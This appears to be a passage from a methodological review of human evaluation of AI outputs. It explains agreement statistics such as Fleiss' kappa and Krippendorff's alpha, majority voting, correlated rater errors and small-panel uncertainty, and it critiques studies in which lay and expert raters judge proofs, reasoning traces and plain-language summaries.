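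Explanations can still contain useful information about a model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures this by having other models predict how the first model will answer related questions, and calculating how much their accuracy rises when they see its explanation. The paper argues that explanations do help, but we can only establish this by checking the predictions against the model's actual answers.

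A trace is more likely to have contributed to the answer when the problem is too hard for the model to answer immediately. Du and colleagues found that traces for hard competition problems almost always contained at least one influential step, while traces for easier problems, including grade-school arithmetic, did so less often. However, lay raters can usually follow only the easier problems, where the model is more likely to have settled on its answer before writing the first step.

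## Does agreement among a few raters show that they are right?

When several raters give the same verdict on a proof, they may all have checked it, or the same feature may have misled them all. Researchers calculate kappa, the usual measure of agreement, from the verdicts alone, so a high kappa does not show that the verdicts are right.

### How kappa works

Fleiss' kappa is a common version for panels of more than two. Suppose n raters each place every proof in one of several categories, such as "valid" and "invalid". If nᵢⱼ of them put proof i in category j, the share of pairs of raters who agree on that proof is

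Pᵢ = Σⱼ nᵢⱼ(nᵢⱼ − 1) / n(n − 1)

The average of Pᵢ over all the proofs is the observed agreement, P. If pⱼ is the share of all verdicts in category j, two verdicts picked at random from the whole study would match with probability Pₑ = Σⱼ pⱼ². Kappa compares the two:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

It equals 1 if the raters always agree and 0 if they agree as often as they would by chance. It is negative if they agree less often than that.

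Suppose five raters judge four proofs, which receive 5, 4, 1 and 0 votes for "valid". Five raters make ten pairs, and all ten agree on the first and last proofs. On each of the other two, the four raters who voted together make six matching pairs, so the agreement is 0.6. The average agreement is P = (1 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 1)/4 = 0.8. Half of the 20 votes were for "valid", so the agreement expected by chance is Pₑ = 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and Fleiss' kappa is κ = (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

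Now suppose the votes for "valid" were 5, 5, 5 and 4. The raters agree more often than before (P = 0.9), but 19 of their 20 votes are for "valid", so Pₑ = 0.905 and kappa is about −0.05. If a strong model produces mostly sound proofs, the panel judging it can therefore have a low kappa even if its members rarely disagree. For the same reason, kappas from different sets of proofs are hard to compare.

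### Perfect agreement without validity

Imagine 100 proofs, of which 50 are valid. Five raters can't follow the steps, so they all approve any proof that ends by neatly restating the claim. Thirty of the valid proofs and 25 of the invalid ones end that way. The raters correctly approve 30 valid proofs and reject 25 invalid ones, so they get 55 out of 100 right, while coin flips would average about 50. Their kappa is still 1 because they never disagree.

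Another panel of five checks the steps. Each member is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, so any two members agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. If valid and invalid proofs are equally common, their kappa is about (0.82 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.64. The other panel, which can't read proofs, has a higher kappa, so choosing between the panels by kappa would favor it.

Low agreement is more informative than high agreement. When two raters disagree on a yes-or-no question with a right answer, one of them is wrong. If pairs of raters disagree on 20% of proofs, their average accuracy can't be above 90%. High agreement doesn't guarantee a minimum accuracy, because raters can agree on a wrong answer.

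### When a majority vote helps

Researchers who take a majority vote hope that individual mistakes will cancel out. If five raters are each right with probability p and err independently, the probability that at least three are right is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

| Each rater is right | The majority is right |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99% |
| 54% | 57% |
| 40% | 32% |

A majority vote among good raters removes most of their mistakes. It removes very few when each rater is right only 54% of the time, which is about how often people in the exam study were right when they saw only a model's answer. At that accuracy, it would take about 250 independent raters for the majority to be right 90% of the time. If raters are right less than half the time, voting makes the result worse.

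The same people can be right more than half the time on some proofs and less than half the time on others. Suppose they are right 90% of the time on proofs with obvious faults and 40% of the time on faulty proofs with believable conclusions, and a study has equal numbers of each. Each rater is right 65% of the time overall. The majority is right 99% of the time on the obvious cases and 32% of the time on the others, which also averages about 65%, so voting makes the panel more consistent but not more accurate overall.

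### Correlated errors

Raters who share a misleading cue don't err independently. If n raters' errors all vary by the same amount and each pair has correlation r, the average of their scores is only as precise as the average from

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent raters. Five raters with r = 0.5 are worth 5/3, or about 1.7. A hundred are worth 1.98. As n grows, the figure approaches 1/r, so no number of such raters is worth more than two independent ones.

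The formula is about averages, but correlated errors also make majority votes less reliable. Suppose the five raters, who are each right 90% of the time, all rely on the same feature for half of the proofs, so that they are right or wrong together on those, and judge the rest independently. The correlation between their errors is then 0.5. Their majority is right 94.6% of the time, compared with 99.1% if they were independent on every proof, so it makes about six times as many mistakes.

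Researchers can't work out r from kappa. Raters may give similar scores because they are all right or because they make the same mistakes, and researchers need the right answers for at least some of the proofs to tell which. Raters do sometimes share errors. In one case, popular answers about which sentences mattered in a trace were wrong more often than right. The formula also leaves out any bias that affects every proof equally, so it would miss an average that is half a point too high because every rater scored half a point too high.

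### Few raters or few items

A study's result would have been somewhat different if the researchers had picked other proofs or other raters. Scoring more proofs reduces only the uncertainty due to the choice of proofs.

*Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (2026) reports 1,056 ratings, but they contain the views of only two people. The raters, both volunteers from the authors' institution, each rated 528 items and gave each item five scores. They practised together on 36 items and later settled 100 of the main items by discussion. The paper describes their factuality scores as a check against the information shown, not as expert verification.

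An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose raters score proofs from 1 to 5 and researchers want the average score that people in general would give a model's proofs. Proofs differ in quality with a standard deviation of 0.8, raters differ in strictness with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the remaining variation has a standard deviation of 0.7. If every rater scores every proof, the variance of the average is

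0.8²/(number of proofs) + 0.5²/(number of raters) + 0.7²/(number of ratings)

The standard error, which is the typical distance between the study's average and the true one, is the square root of this.

| Raters | Proofs | Who rates what | Ratings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 333 | Everyone rates every proof | 999 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 50 | Everyone rates every proof | 1,000 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 10 | Everyone rates every proof | 1,000 | 0.26 |
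| 100 | 1,000 | Each person rates 10 different proofs | 1,000 | 0.06 |

Researchers who treated the 999 ratings by three people as independent would report a standard error of about 0.04, roughly an eighth of the correct figure. Even with unlimited proofs, the standard error for three raters would be 0.29, because the estimate would still depend on how strict those three happened to be. The last design in the table is the most precise, but researchers could not calculate agreement from it because no two people rate the same proof.

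When each rater scores proofs from both models, comparing the models' average scores cancels out differences in strictness but not differences in taste. If half of all readers prefer model A's style and half prefer model B's, three readers picked at random will all prefer the same model a quarter of the time, and five will do so one time in 16. Even a unanimous panel of five is therefore fairly weak evidence of what most readers prefer, no matter how many proofs they compare.

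These calculations also assume that the raters are a random sample of the people the study is about. Two of the researchers' colleagues are not a random sample, and no statistical method can correct for that.

### Allowing for both

A mixed-effects model is a statistical method that accounts for uncertainty from both the choice of proofs and the choice of raters. It divides each score into an average for the AI system, an adjustment for the proof, an adjustment for the rater and leftover noise. Researchers can add a term for how much each rater favours each system. They treat the proofs and raters as samples from larger groups and estimate how much each group varies, so the margin of error covers new proofs and new raters.

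Three raters give little information about how much people vary, so the margin of error should be very wide. If researchers treat each rater's average preference as a single observation, the 95% confidence interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the mean for three raters, 1.2 for five and 0.5 for twenty.

A bootstrap does a similar job by resampling the study's own data. Researchers draw a new panel from the original raters, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and draw a new set of items in the same way. They recalculate the result from the selected raters' scores on the selected items, then repeat the whole process perhaps a thousand times. The spread of the results estimates the uncertainty. This estimate is crude for tiny panels. With three raters, one draw in nine consists of the same person three times, and the part of the standard error due to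 raters comes out about 18% too small.

Researchers have to keep each selected rater's scores together across items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured what happens when researchers don't. In one of their data sets, the same 123 people rated 350 chatbot conversations for safety. The team simulated two AI systems, one that matched the human ratings and one with 30% of its responses randomly altered, and tested whether the difference in accuracy was larger than chance would explain.

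Drawing new raters separately for each conversation, as if nobody had rated more than one, gave a p-value of 0.019 with 5,000 ratings. Drawing one panel for all the conversations gave 0.045 with the same number of ratings, so ignoring the repeated raters made the evidence look stronger than it was. With only 20% of responses altered, the first method gave a significant difference with 25,000 ratings, while the second gave none with 50,000, the largest number tried.

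### Dividing a budget

Researchers with a fixed number of ratings have to choose between more items and more raters per item, and recent advice conflicts. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that using as many as 100 ratings per item can make a comparison more reproducible than spreading the same number of ratings over more items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings of systems were consistently more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings each on half as many documents.

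Pandita and colleagues studied a data set of social media comments that people had rated for toxicity. They found that comparisons based on the most common label worked best with one rating per comment. Comparisons based on the whole spread of opinion needed more ratings, and one measure needed 20 per comment. These results suggest that researchers need to ask more people about each item when the result depends more on how opinions differ.

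People can reasonably disagree about whether a comment is toxic or an explanation is clear. But whether a proof is valid usually has a right answer, so a study of validity has less reason to measure how much opinions vary. Extra raters help such a study mainly by catching one another's mistakes, which they can't do if they all make the same ones.

Some researchers work out the best way to split their budget between more raters per input and more inputs for their own task. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) used crowd workers to evaluate descriptions of what individual neurons in a neural network respond to. The researchers ran a pilot to estimate the error for different numbers of raters at each cost. With about 70 cents to spend on each description, they chose two raters per input and 90 inputs per neuron. When they also used predictions from another AI model, one rater per input did almost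 as well.

Having too few raters can also limit a study's precision, however many items they judge. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that below a certain number of AI judges, no number of items was enough to reach the target precision. The example of three raters and unlimited proofs has the same problem.

Formulas for study size can hide the limits of using only a few raters. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) estimates that a preference comparison needs about 2.63/δ² judgements, where δ is how far the winning model's share is from 50%. If people prefer one model 56% of the time, δ is 0.06 and the study needs about 731 judgements. The paper rightly warns that a smaller study that finds no difference has not shown that the models are equally good. But the formula has no term for the number of raters, and 731 judgements by three people would be weaker evidence than one judgement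 each from 731 people. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives a formula for how many items people must review when an AI judge has scored them all, but acknowledges that the formula does not account for unreliable human raters.

### Three annotators and ten legal arguments

In *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*, Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues (2025) had students label errors in models' answers to multiple-choice questions on US civil procedure. To measure agreement, three annotators separately labelled ten reasoning chains by the small model Mistral-7B. Kappas for the three pairs were 0.862, 0.783 and 0.813, an average of 0.819, which the researchers call "almost perfect" agreement.

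The guidelines required annotators to check their labels against answers written by legal experts, which came with explanations. Mishra and colleagues say that annotators need the expert answer to detect a "misinterpretation", the label for most of the errors found in this model's steps. The high kappa is therefore good evidence that students can apply a list of error types consistently when they have an expert's answer, but it is no evidence that they could find legal errors without one.

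Ten chains are also very few. Mistral's chains averaged 4.5 steps before the conclusion, so the annotators probably labelled about 45 such steps. If they had only decided whether each step contained an error, a 95% interval for a kappa of 0.82 would run from roughly 0.6 to 1. The true interval is probably wider because steps in the same chain are related. Labelling one chain took 30 to 60 minutes, so the researchers had reason to keep the test small.

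Mistral was the smallest model in the study, and the researchers chose it for early analysis because they expected it to make more kinds of mistakes. Annotators may agree less about a stronger model's errors, which could be subtler. The study's human labels covered 120 chains from four models and became the standard for testing an automatic judge, but the kappa comes only from Mistral's chains.

### Selecting raters who agree

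In *RECAP*, Kang, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked ten people to compare reasoning about images by models trained with three methods, one of them the researchers' own. For each of 100 questions, annotators saw the image and three anonymous reasoning traces in random order. They ranked the traces on coherence and on how well they used the image.

Before starting, each annotator had to reach a kappa of at least 0.70 with reference rankings for five practice questions. Two of the authors and two outside reviewers had written these rankings. The researchers would also have removed anyone whose average kappa with the other annotators was below 0.40, but they didn't have to remove anyone.

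These rules can keep out people who are careless or misunderstand the task. They also select people who see the task as the researchers do, so the raters agree partly because of how they were chosen. Kang and colleagues don't report how many candidates failed the practice test. If many did, the final ten could have unusual views about what makes good reasoning.

A rule that removes raters who disagree with the majority can remove the only one who is right. Suppose a sixth person joined the five raters who approve proofs with neat endings, and judged all 100 proofs correctly. This person would agree with each of the others on 55 proofs, which gives a kappa of 0.1, so the *RECAP* rule would remove the sixth rater.

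Even after selection, agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.55 for use of the image and 0.48 for coherence. The annotators still clearly preferred the researchers' method for use of the image, where it won 62.1% of the rankings, compared with 23.7% and 14.2% for the other two. They could see the image and didn't know which method had produced each trace, so their rankings are useful evidence about how the traces looked to them.

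To test whether the preference was due to chance, the researchers reduced the ten rankings for each question to a majority winner, then ran a test across the 100 questions. That test accounts for chance in which questions were chosen, but not in which people were. The researchers could address this by reporting how many of the ten annotators preferred their method overall. If all ten did, chance would be an unlikely explanation, since ten people picked at random from an evenly divided population would all prefer the same one of two methods only about one time in 500.

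### Crowd workers who agreed with each other

The example of the raters and neat endings is imaginary, but SummEval, a widely used set of summary ratings published in 2021, contains a real case that looks similar. It covers 1,600 summaries of news articles, generated by 16 systems that are now old. Five crowd workers and three experts in summarisation scored each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, relevance, fluency and consistency, which here means faithfulness to the source article.

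SummEval measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but can count a disagreement between 1 and 5 as worse than one between 4 and 5. The crowd workers' alpha was 0.49. The experts' alpha was 0.41 in the first round and rose to 0.71 after a second round in which they corrected their scores. A researcher who had only the first-round figures would have trusted the crowd slightly more.

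In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) compared the crowd's median score for each summary with the experts' median.

| Criterion | Alpha between crowd and experts | Alpha between each expert and the other two (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Relevance | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Consistency | −0.35 | 0.75 |
| Fluency | −0.39 | 0.57 |

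The crowd workers also barely distinguished between the four criteria. Haldar and colleagues calculated alpha between pairs of criteria, treating the scores for each as if they came from a different rater. The average was 0.45 for the crowd and 0.05 for the experts. The experts' scores for coherence and relevance tended to go together, as did those for consistency and fluency, but the two pairs were slightly negatively related to each other. The crowd workers seem to have formed one general impression of each summary and used it to score all four criteria. If so, their agreement about consistency was largely agreement about that general impression.

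The negative alpha values may overstate how much the experts and the crowd disagreed. The experts gave most summaries very high scores for consistency and fluency, while the crowd's scores were more spread out and most often 4. Suppose one group gives every summary a 5 and the other gives every summary a 4. Their scores never match, but scores drawn at random from the two groups combined would match half the time, so alpha is negative even though neither group ranked any summary above another.

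This happened with one of the AI judges in the study. Its fluency scores had an alpha of −0.38 with the experts' scores, but its ranking of the summaries agreed modestly with theirs (a rank correlation of 0.25). Haldar and colleagues don't report rank correlations for the crowd, so the crowd may have been better at telling faithful summaries from unfaithful ones than −0.35 suggests. The coherence result is harder to explain this way, because the experts gave high and low scores about equally often.

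The experts' scores can be wrong too. The experts agreed least on relevance, where people can reasonably differ about what matters in an article. Faithfulness is easier to settle, because anyone who doubts a score can check it against the article. The five *ProofTeller* raters could also have agreed on wrong scores, and their kappas of 0.44 to 0.81 can't show whether they noticed errors in logic.

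### When the question is unclear

Raters may also disagree because the quality they are judging has no settled meaning. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues found this when they built ProofRank, a test of the style of machine-written proofs (*Not All Proofs Are Equal*, 2026). Three of the authors and an outsider with experience at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad compared pairs of proofs on five qualities, and for each quality they chose the better proof or stated no preference.

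The researchers scored agreement as 100% when two people gave the same answer, 50% when only one had a preference, and 0% when they had opposite preferences. People who chose at random would score about 50%.

| Quality | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Insightfulness | 85.1% |
| Computational ease | 84.8% |
| Elegance | 83.0% |
| Cognitive simplicity | 80.7% |
| Conciseness | 58.2% |

The annotators agreed least by far on conciseness, even though it sounds more objective than insight or elegance. They explained that the proofs were wordy in different ways. One proof might restate the goal several times while another spelled out trivial algebra, and which proof a reader judged more concise depended on which habit bothered them more.

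These annotators had strong mathematical backgrounds, so more training would probably not have resolved their disagreement about wordiness. In the Open Proof Corpus, specialists mostly disagreed because one of them had overlooked an error, and a judge who has missed an error can accept the correction once someone points it out. But people who object to different kinds of wordiness can still disagree after they understand each other's objections.

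A majority vote on conciseness would have hidden this by producing a winner for every pair. Petrov and colleagues instead replaced the raters' judgement with a calculated score. They had an AI model shorten each proof as much as possible without changing the argument, then divided the original number of words by the new one. A proof that shrinks from 600 words to 200 scores 3, and one that shrinks from 300 to 200 scores 1.5, so the second is more concise. Scores within 10% of each other count as a tie.

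The new measure makes comparisons repeatable by choosing one meaning of "concise". When the researchers used a different model to do the shortening, the ranking of the AI systems stayed nearly the same. The measure matched the human preferences 59.9% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another. Those preferences are too inconsistent to show whether the researchers chose the meaning that matters to readers.

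## When are lay raters the right people to ask?

Researchers can learn what matters to the readers of an explanation by asking or testing them. If the text is for people without training in its subject, a study should measure how well such people understand it. A specialist who says they would understand it is only guessing, and the guess may well be too optimistic, because people who know something tend to overestimate how many others know it.

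### Matching the raters to the claim

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) sorted evaluations of explanations by who takes part and how realistic the task is. They argued that researchers should choose the kind of evaluation that matches what they claim to have achieved.

| Kind of evaluation | Who takes part | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
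| Application-grounded | The people who would use the system | The real task, or part of it | Testing whether students learn more from a program that gives homework hints |
| Human-grounded | Other people, who may be lay | A simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one | Predicting a system's output from an explanation |
| Functionally-grounded | Nobody | A formal measure replaces human judgement | Counting how many variables a model uses |

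Doshi-Velez and Kim mention lay people under human-grounded evaluation, where they are cheaper and easier to find than specialists. Their main example of application-grounded evaluation has doctors diagnosing patients, but the intended users of a homework program are students, who have no special training. So whether lay raters are substitutes for someone else depends on the claim being tested. Untrained adults would be the right people to judge a leaflet about vaccines, but a poor choice for a tool that helps radiologists read scans.

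Lay people can also answer questions that aren't specific to any profession, such as which kinds of explanations people understand best when they have very little time. The results apply to a real setting only if the study's simpler task keeps the features that matter in that setting. For a drone pilot, these might include having to watch the drone while listening to a warning.

### Guessing what another reader needs

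In *ELI-Why*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) compared guesses about an audience with reports from that audience. They had GPT-4, now an old model, answer questions such as "Why do leaves change color in the fall?" for people with an elementary-school, high-school or graduate education. Raters playing the role of an educator read each answer and guessed which of the three groups it was for. Across 400 questions, the majority's guess matched the intended group about half the time. For 40 questions, the researchers had also picked explanations for each group from websites, and raters matched 79% of those to the intended group.

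The researchers then recruited adults from each group, with physics and psychology graduates representing the most educated. These learners read GPT-4 explanations that the role-playing educators had matched to the right group. They said whether each explanation introduced a concept that was new to them and, if so, whether it connected to something they already knew. An explanation counted as informative only if both answers were yes.

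For physics graduates, only 19% of the questions had an explanation that was informative and written for their level. Educators had judged these explanations suitable for graduates, but the graduates mostly learned nothing new from them or couldn't connect them to what they knew. The questions may be part of the problem, since a physicist who already knows why the sky is blue can't learn it from any answer. But the explanations from websites did better with every group, so GPT-4's writing was probably also part of the problem.

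The elementary-school group has a different weakness. Its members were adults whose schooling had ended early, and their needs may be quite different from a ten-year-old's.

### When the readers are specialists

When an explanation is meant for specialists, lay raters have to guess whether it is good. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts whether a patient will develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The model might predict correctly and justify its answer by the patient's demeanour. A lay reader could find that sensible, but an experienced clinician would give more weight to advanced age and a high temperature.

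Havaldar and colleagues call an explanation plausible if it seems reasonable to an average observer, and expert-aligned if it uses the considerations a specialist would. To measure expert alignment, they worked with five medical specialists, three cosmologists and two psychologists on seven tasks, such as classifying exploding stars and deciding where it is safe to cut during gallbladder surgery. An AI research tool drafted criteria for each task from the published literature, and the specialists removed wrong or irrelevant ones and added any that were missing. One criterion for the sepsis task is that being over 65 raises the risk.

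A language model scores each explanation against the list. It splits the explanation into single claims, discards those that are unsupported or irrelevant, and groups the rest by criterion. Each group scores 1 if it fully captures its criterion, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. Each claim gets the score of its highest-scoring group, discarded claims get 0, and the explanation's score is the average across all its claims. Suppose an explanation contains three claims: the patient is 72, the temperature is "a bit off" and the patient seems withdrawn. If those claims scored 1, 0.5 and 0, the explanation would score 0.5.

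Lay raters could not have written these lists, because they don't know which signs matter, but applying a finished list takes less knowledge. To check the model's scoring, six doctoral students in machine learning, trained by the specialists, judged 35 explanations, and their judgements mostly agreed with the model's. This check can't reveal mistakes in the criteria, which reflect the views of very few people for each task.

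A high score is also weak evidence that the model's answer is right. Across the seven tasks and six models, expert alignment and accuracy were mostly unrelated. An explanation can mention everything a clinician would look for even when the prediction is wrong, so specialists can approve of the explanation without having checked the answer.

### Asking people and testing them

Even with the right readers, researchers must choose between asking them whether they understood and testing whether they did. A student might honestly report understanding a faulty proof that two odd numbers add up to an even number. Asking the student whether the proof covers 3 + 5 would better show whether they understood it.

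Doshi-Velez and Kim list both kinds of task. Researchers can show people two explanations and ask which is better. They can also give people an explanation and a new case, and ask what the system would do, or what would have to change for it to do something else. Unlike preferences, these answers can be right or wrong. For instance, people who have read why a bank's program refused one loan could predict its decision on another application.

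In *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) got different results when they asked readers to rate summaries than when they tested readers' comprehension. They took 50 abstracts of biomedical papers, each with a plain-language summary by a human author, and had GPT-4 write six more summaries of each. The readers were 150 American crowd workers who had no medical training and had taken no advanced biology courses. They rated a summary from 1 to 5 on qualities such as simplicity and coherence, and answered three multiple-choice questions about the study's purpose, methods and results.

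The readers rated the GPT-4 summaries about as highly as the human ones, but answered significantly more questions correctly after reading the human ones. The GPT-4 summaries had scored as easier on standard readability formulas, which estimate difficulty from features such as word and sentence length. A researcher could therefore have concluded that the GPT-4 summaries were better, equal or worse, depending on the measure.

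The test has its own weaknesses. Another model, Llama-3, wrote the questions, and the method description doesn't identify its source text. If Llama-3 used the human summaries, the questions would favour facts that those summaries happened to include. The readers also wrote down what they remembered, and the human summaries had no significant advantage on that measure, although the paper's discussion counts it in their favour.

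Readers who rated a summary more highly tended to do slightly better on the questions. Readers' reports of their own knowledge were less helpful. Of those who called themselves experts on a summary's topic, 21% answered all three questions correctly, compared with 53% of those who had never come across the topic. Guo and colleagues suggest that the self-declared experts were overconfident, but carelessness is at least as likely an explanation, since the study had excluded people with medical training and these readers tended to spend less time on the task.

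A newer study, which Guo also worked on, found no detectable link between ratings and understanding. In *ReLay*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) had 50 Americans without medical training read three expert-written summaries of medical reviews. The same people then asked a chatbot about three other reviews and read summaries a model had tailored to their questions. Their average comprehension score rose from 9.03 to 9.83, and their ratings rose on all nine qualities. But people who gave higher ratings did not understand more, as every correlation between ratings and comprehension was between −0.08 and 0.08.

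With 50 people, a true correlation of up to about 0.3 could easily produce such a result. Many readers also got perfect scores after the tailored summaries, which makes any link harder to see. Both studies are therefore compatible with a link too weak for a rating to show whether a particular reader has understood.

The higher comprehension scores in the study by Chan and colleagues don't prove that the tailored summaries were better. Everyone read the expert-written summaries first, so practice may have helped with the later ones. Readers may also have learned the answers from the chatbot before they saw the summary. And the researchers invited 128 eligible people, but the results include only the 50 who completed every stage.

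Specialists still had a part in this study, as three medical annotators chose which of GPT-4o's draft comprehension questions to use. Lay readers can show whether they understood the main point of a medical review, but someone who knows medicine has to decide what that point is.

Testing the intended readers on a large scale is practical when they are members of the public. Recruiting thousands of surgeons or astronomers would be far harder. Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, randomly assigned 4,563 people to read either original texts or versions that a model had simplified. The 31 texts came from fields such as law, finance and biomedicine. Participants answered multiple-choice questions and rated how easy the task felt. Those who read the simplified texts rated it 0.33 points easier on a five-point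 scale.

### Finding planted errors in six formats

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) asked people about reasoning traces and tested the same people on them. GPT-5 answered arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats: a direct answer, plain step-by-step reasoning, several attempts with a majority vote, a plan followed by its execution, a series of smaller questions, and a general template applied to the problem. The researchers kept the 27 of 140 candidate problems that GPT-5 got right in every format. They planted a single error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in each of 42 traces for nine of these problems.

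Fifty people took part. In the error task, each person saw one problem in all six formats, some with a planted error and some without. They picked the step that contained an error, or answered "no error" or "I cannot determine". At the end, they chose the format they found most helpful overall, and five saw no difference.

| Format | Most helpful overall (votes) | Planted errors noticed | Errors located, if a step was picked | False alarms on correct traces |
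|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 | 25 of 26 (96%) | 15 of 25 (60%) | 3 of 24 (13%) |
| Step by step | 11 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 21 of 22 (95%) | 2 of 26 (8%) |
| Majority vote | 0 | 43 of 46 (93%) | 30 of 41 (73%) | 13 of 104 (13%) |
| Plan, then solution | 13 | 23 of 24 (96%) | 12 of 21 (57%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| Smaller questions | 11 | 24 of 26 (92%) | 19 of 21 (90%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| General template | 7 | 26 of 27 (96%) | 12 of 23 (52%) | 4 of 23 (17%) |

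People noticed almost every planted error in every format. That is much better than lay readers do with hard exam answers or faulty proofs, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The problems were easy, and the traces averaged fewer than four steps. People saw the same problem six times, so a wrong number in one version could stand out against the others. The researchers also counted "I cannot determine" as noticing an error.

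The formats differed more in how well people located the errors. Those who picked a step chose the right one 95% of the time in step-by-step traces and 57% of the time in planned ones. If errors were equally easy to locate in both formats, a gap this large would appear less than 1% of the time. But people did nearly as well with the series of smaller questions (90%) as with step-by-step traces, so dividing a problem into explicit parts doesn't always make its errors harder to find.

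Lim and colleagues also conclude that the planned and divided formats led to more false alarms than the step-by-step format. The planned and divided formats each had five false alarms and the step-by-step format had two. Chance alone would produce gaps that large in roughly a quarter to two-fifths of such studies.

According to the researchers, people preferred the planned and divided formats even though plain steps served them better. The overall votes only weakly support this, since the planned format beat plain steps by 13 votes to 11. When asked which format made it easiest to see where the reasoning went wrong, people most often chose the series of smaller questions (13 votes) and plain steps (10). These were the two formats in which they had located errors best, so their answers to this question were a better guide to their performance than their overall preference was.

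The participants were students recruited in courses the principal investigator taught at Oregon State University. They only had to be adults who were comfortable reading English. The researchers asked about their experience with programming and AI but don't report the answers, so it is unclear how closely the students resemble the public. This matters less for short arithmetic and factual problems, whose steps most adults can check, than it would for proofs.

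### When explanations seem to make no difference

Testing is informative only if people who understand more get better scores. Two studies of logical explanations show how this can fail. In July 2026, Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues published *In the Heart of the Beholder*, which reports on experiments with description logics. These are the formal languages in which researchers write ontologies, such as those behind the *ProofTeller* proofs. The team hoped to learn how to adapt explanations to people who use logic-based systems but aren't logicians.

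One experiment tested ways to explain why a conclusion doesn't follow. For example, knowing that a pizza has several vegetarian ingredients doesn't establish that it is vegetarian, because it might also have ingredients that aren't. A program can explain this with a counterexample, which is a possible situation where all the stated facts hold but the conclusion is false. Or it can list statements that would make the conclusion follow if added to the facts. The researchers gave some students counterexamples, some lists, and the rest no explanation. The students then judged which of 24 similar statements followed from a set of facts about pizzas or films.

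The researchers had calculated that they needed 158 students for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. They recruited 63 from a computer science course, which lowered the chance to about 40%.

| Explanation | Students | Average score out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 21.17 |
| Counterexample | 24 | 21.54 |
| List of missing statements | 21 | 20.81 |

The differences between the groups were well within what chance would produce, but this doesn't show that the explanations were useless. Students without an explanation already got 88% of the answers right, so even a perfect explanation could have added only 2.83 points. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of counterexamples, calculated from the published averages, runs from a loss of about 1.5 points to a gain of about 2.2. The study could therefore have missed an effect large enough to prevent three-quarters of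 the mistakes students made without an explanation.

Researchers call this a ceiling effect. Most people score so close to the maximum that a better explanation can't raise their scores much. The students were the wrong people for this test because they could do the task without help. To measure how much an explanation helps, researchers need readers who would otherwise make mistakes.

In another study, the same group interviewed 18 regular users of Protégé, a program for building ontologies, while they repaired ontologies with and without explanations. Sixteen preferred the lists to no explanation, and 15 preferred the counterexamples to no explanation. These were the intended users doing something close to their usual work, so their preferences are good evidence of what such users want, but they don't show whether the explanations led to better repairs.

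Another experiment tested whether people who know a subject need less of a proof explained to them. Real experts differ from novices in many ways, so the researchers tried to create experts. They recruited people online and gave each two proofs, one about magical artefacts and one about science fiction. Before one of the proofs, participants watched a video explaining background facts that covered about half its steps. They then clicked to reveal as many steps as they needed and filled in five blanks in a summary of the proof. The researchers excluded people who got three or more blanks wrong, which left 95 participants.

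The video had no significant effect on the number of clicks, the time people took or how difficult they found the task. With 95 people who each did both tasks, the study had a good chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so this is reasonable evidence that a short video didn't greatly change how people used this interface. The researchers didn't check whether the video had made anyone an expert, so the study can't show that expertise makes no difference.

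To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers had seven people who knew some logic do the same tasks, then interviewed them. Some had opened the whole proof even after watching the video because they weren't sure they could trust it. Across the two studies, 39 of the 102 participants revealed every step of the proof that came with a video. Practice seems to have mattered more than the video, since 77 participants finished their second proof faster than their first, but only 46 were faster on the proof that came with a video.

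The instructions also conflicted. They told participants to open a step only when they needed it, but also to study the proof so they could fill in the blanks. Some of the seven prioritized the first instruction, some prioritized the second, and others looked for a compromise. The number of clicks therefore partly measured which instruction a person chose to follow.

The interviews also showed that people could pass the comprehension test without looking at the proof. Each blank had three options, and participants could often tell from the wording of the summary which one fitted. Someone guessing at random would get at least three of the five blanks right 21% of the time. In the online study, 80 of the 95 participants filled in every blank correctly, but their scores can't show how many had understood the proof or even read it.

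A test of a medical summary could fail if the right answers are the ones that sound most sensible. Researchers can check for this by giving the questions to similar people who haven't read the summary. If those people score almost as well as the readers, the test measures general knowledge or skill at guessing, and high scores are no evidence that the summary worked.

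## Which changes of design let lay raters judge more?

Lay raters miss many faults when they read a difficult argument once, alone, and give it a single score. Researchers can instead ask about one step at a time, choose and train raters, redraw the reasoning as a diagram, supply arguments against it, or give part of the job to specialists. Some of these changes help people check steps they already know enough to check, but there is less evidence that any of them makes up for missing knowledge.

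### Smaller questions

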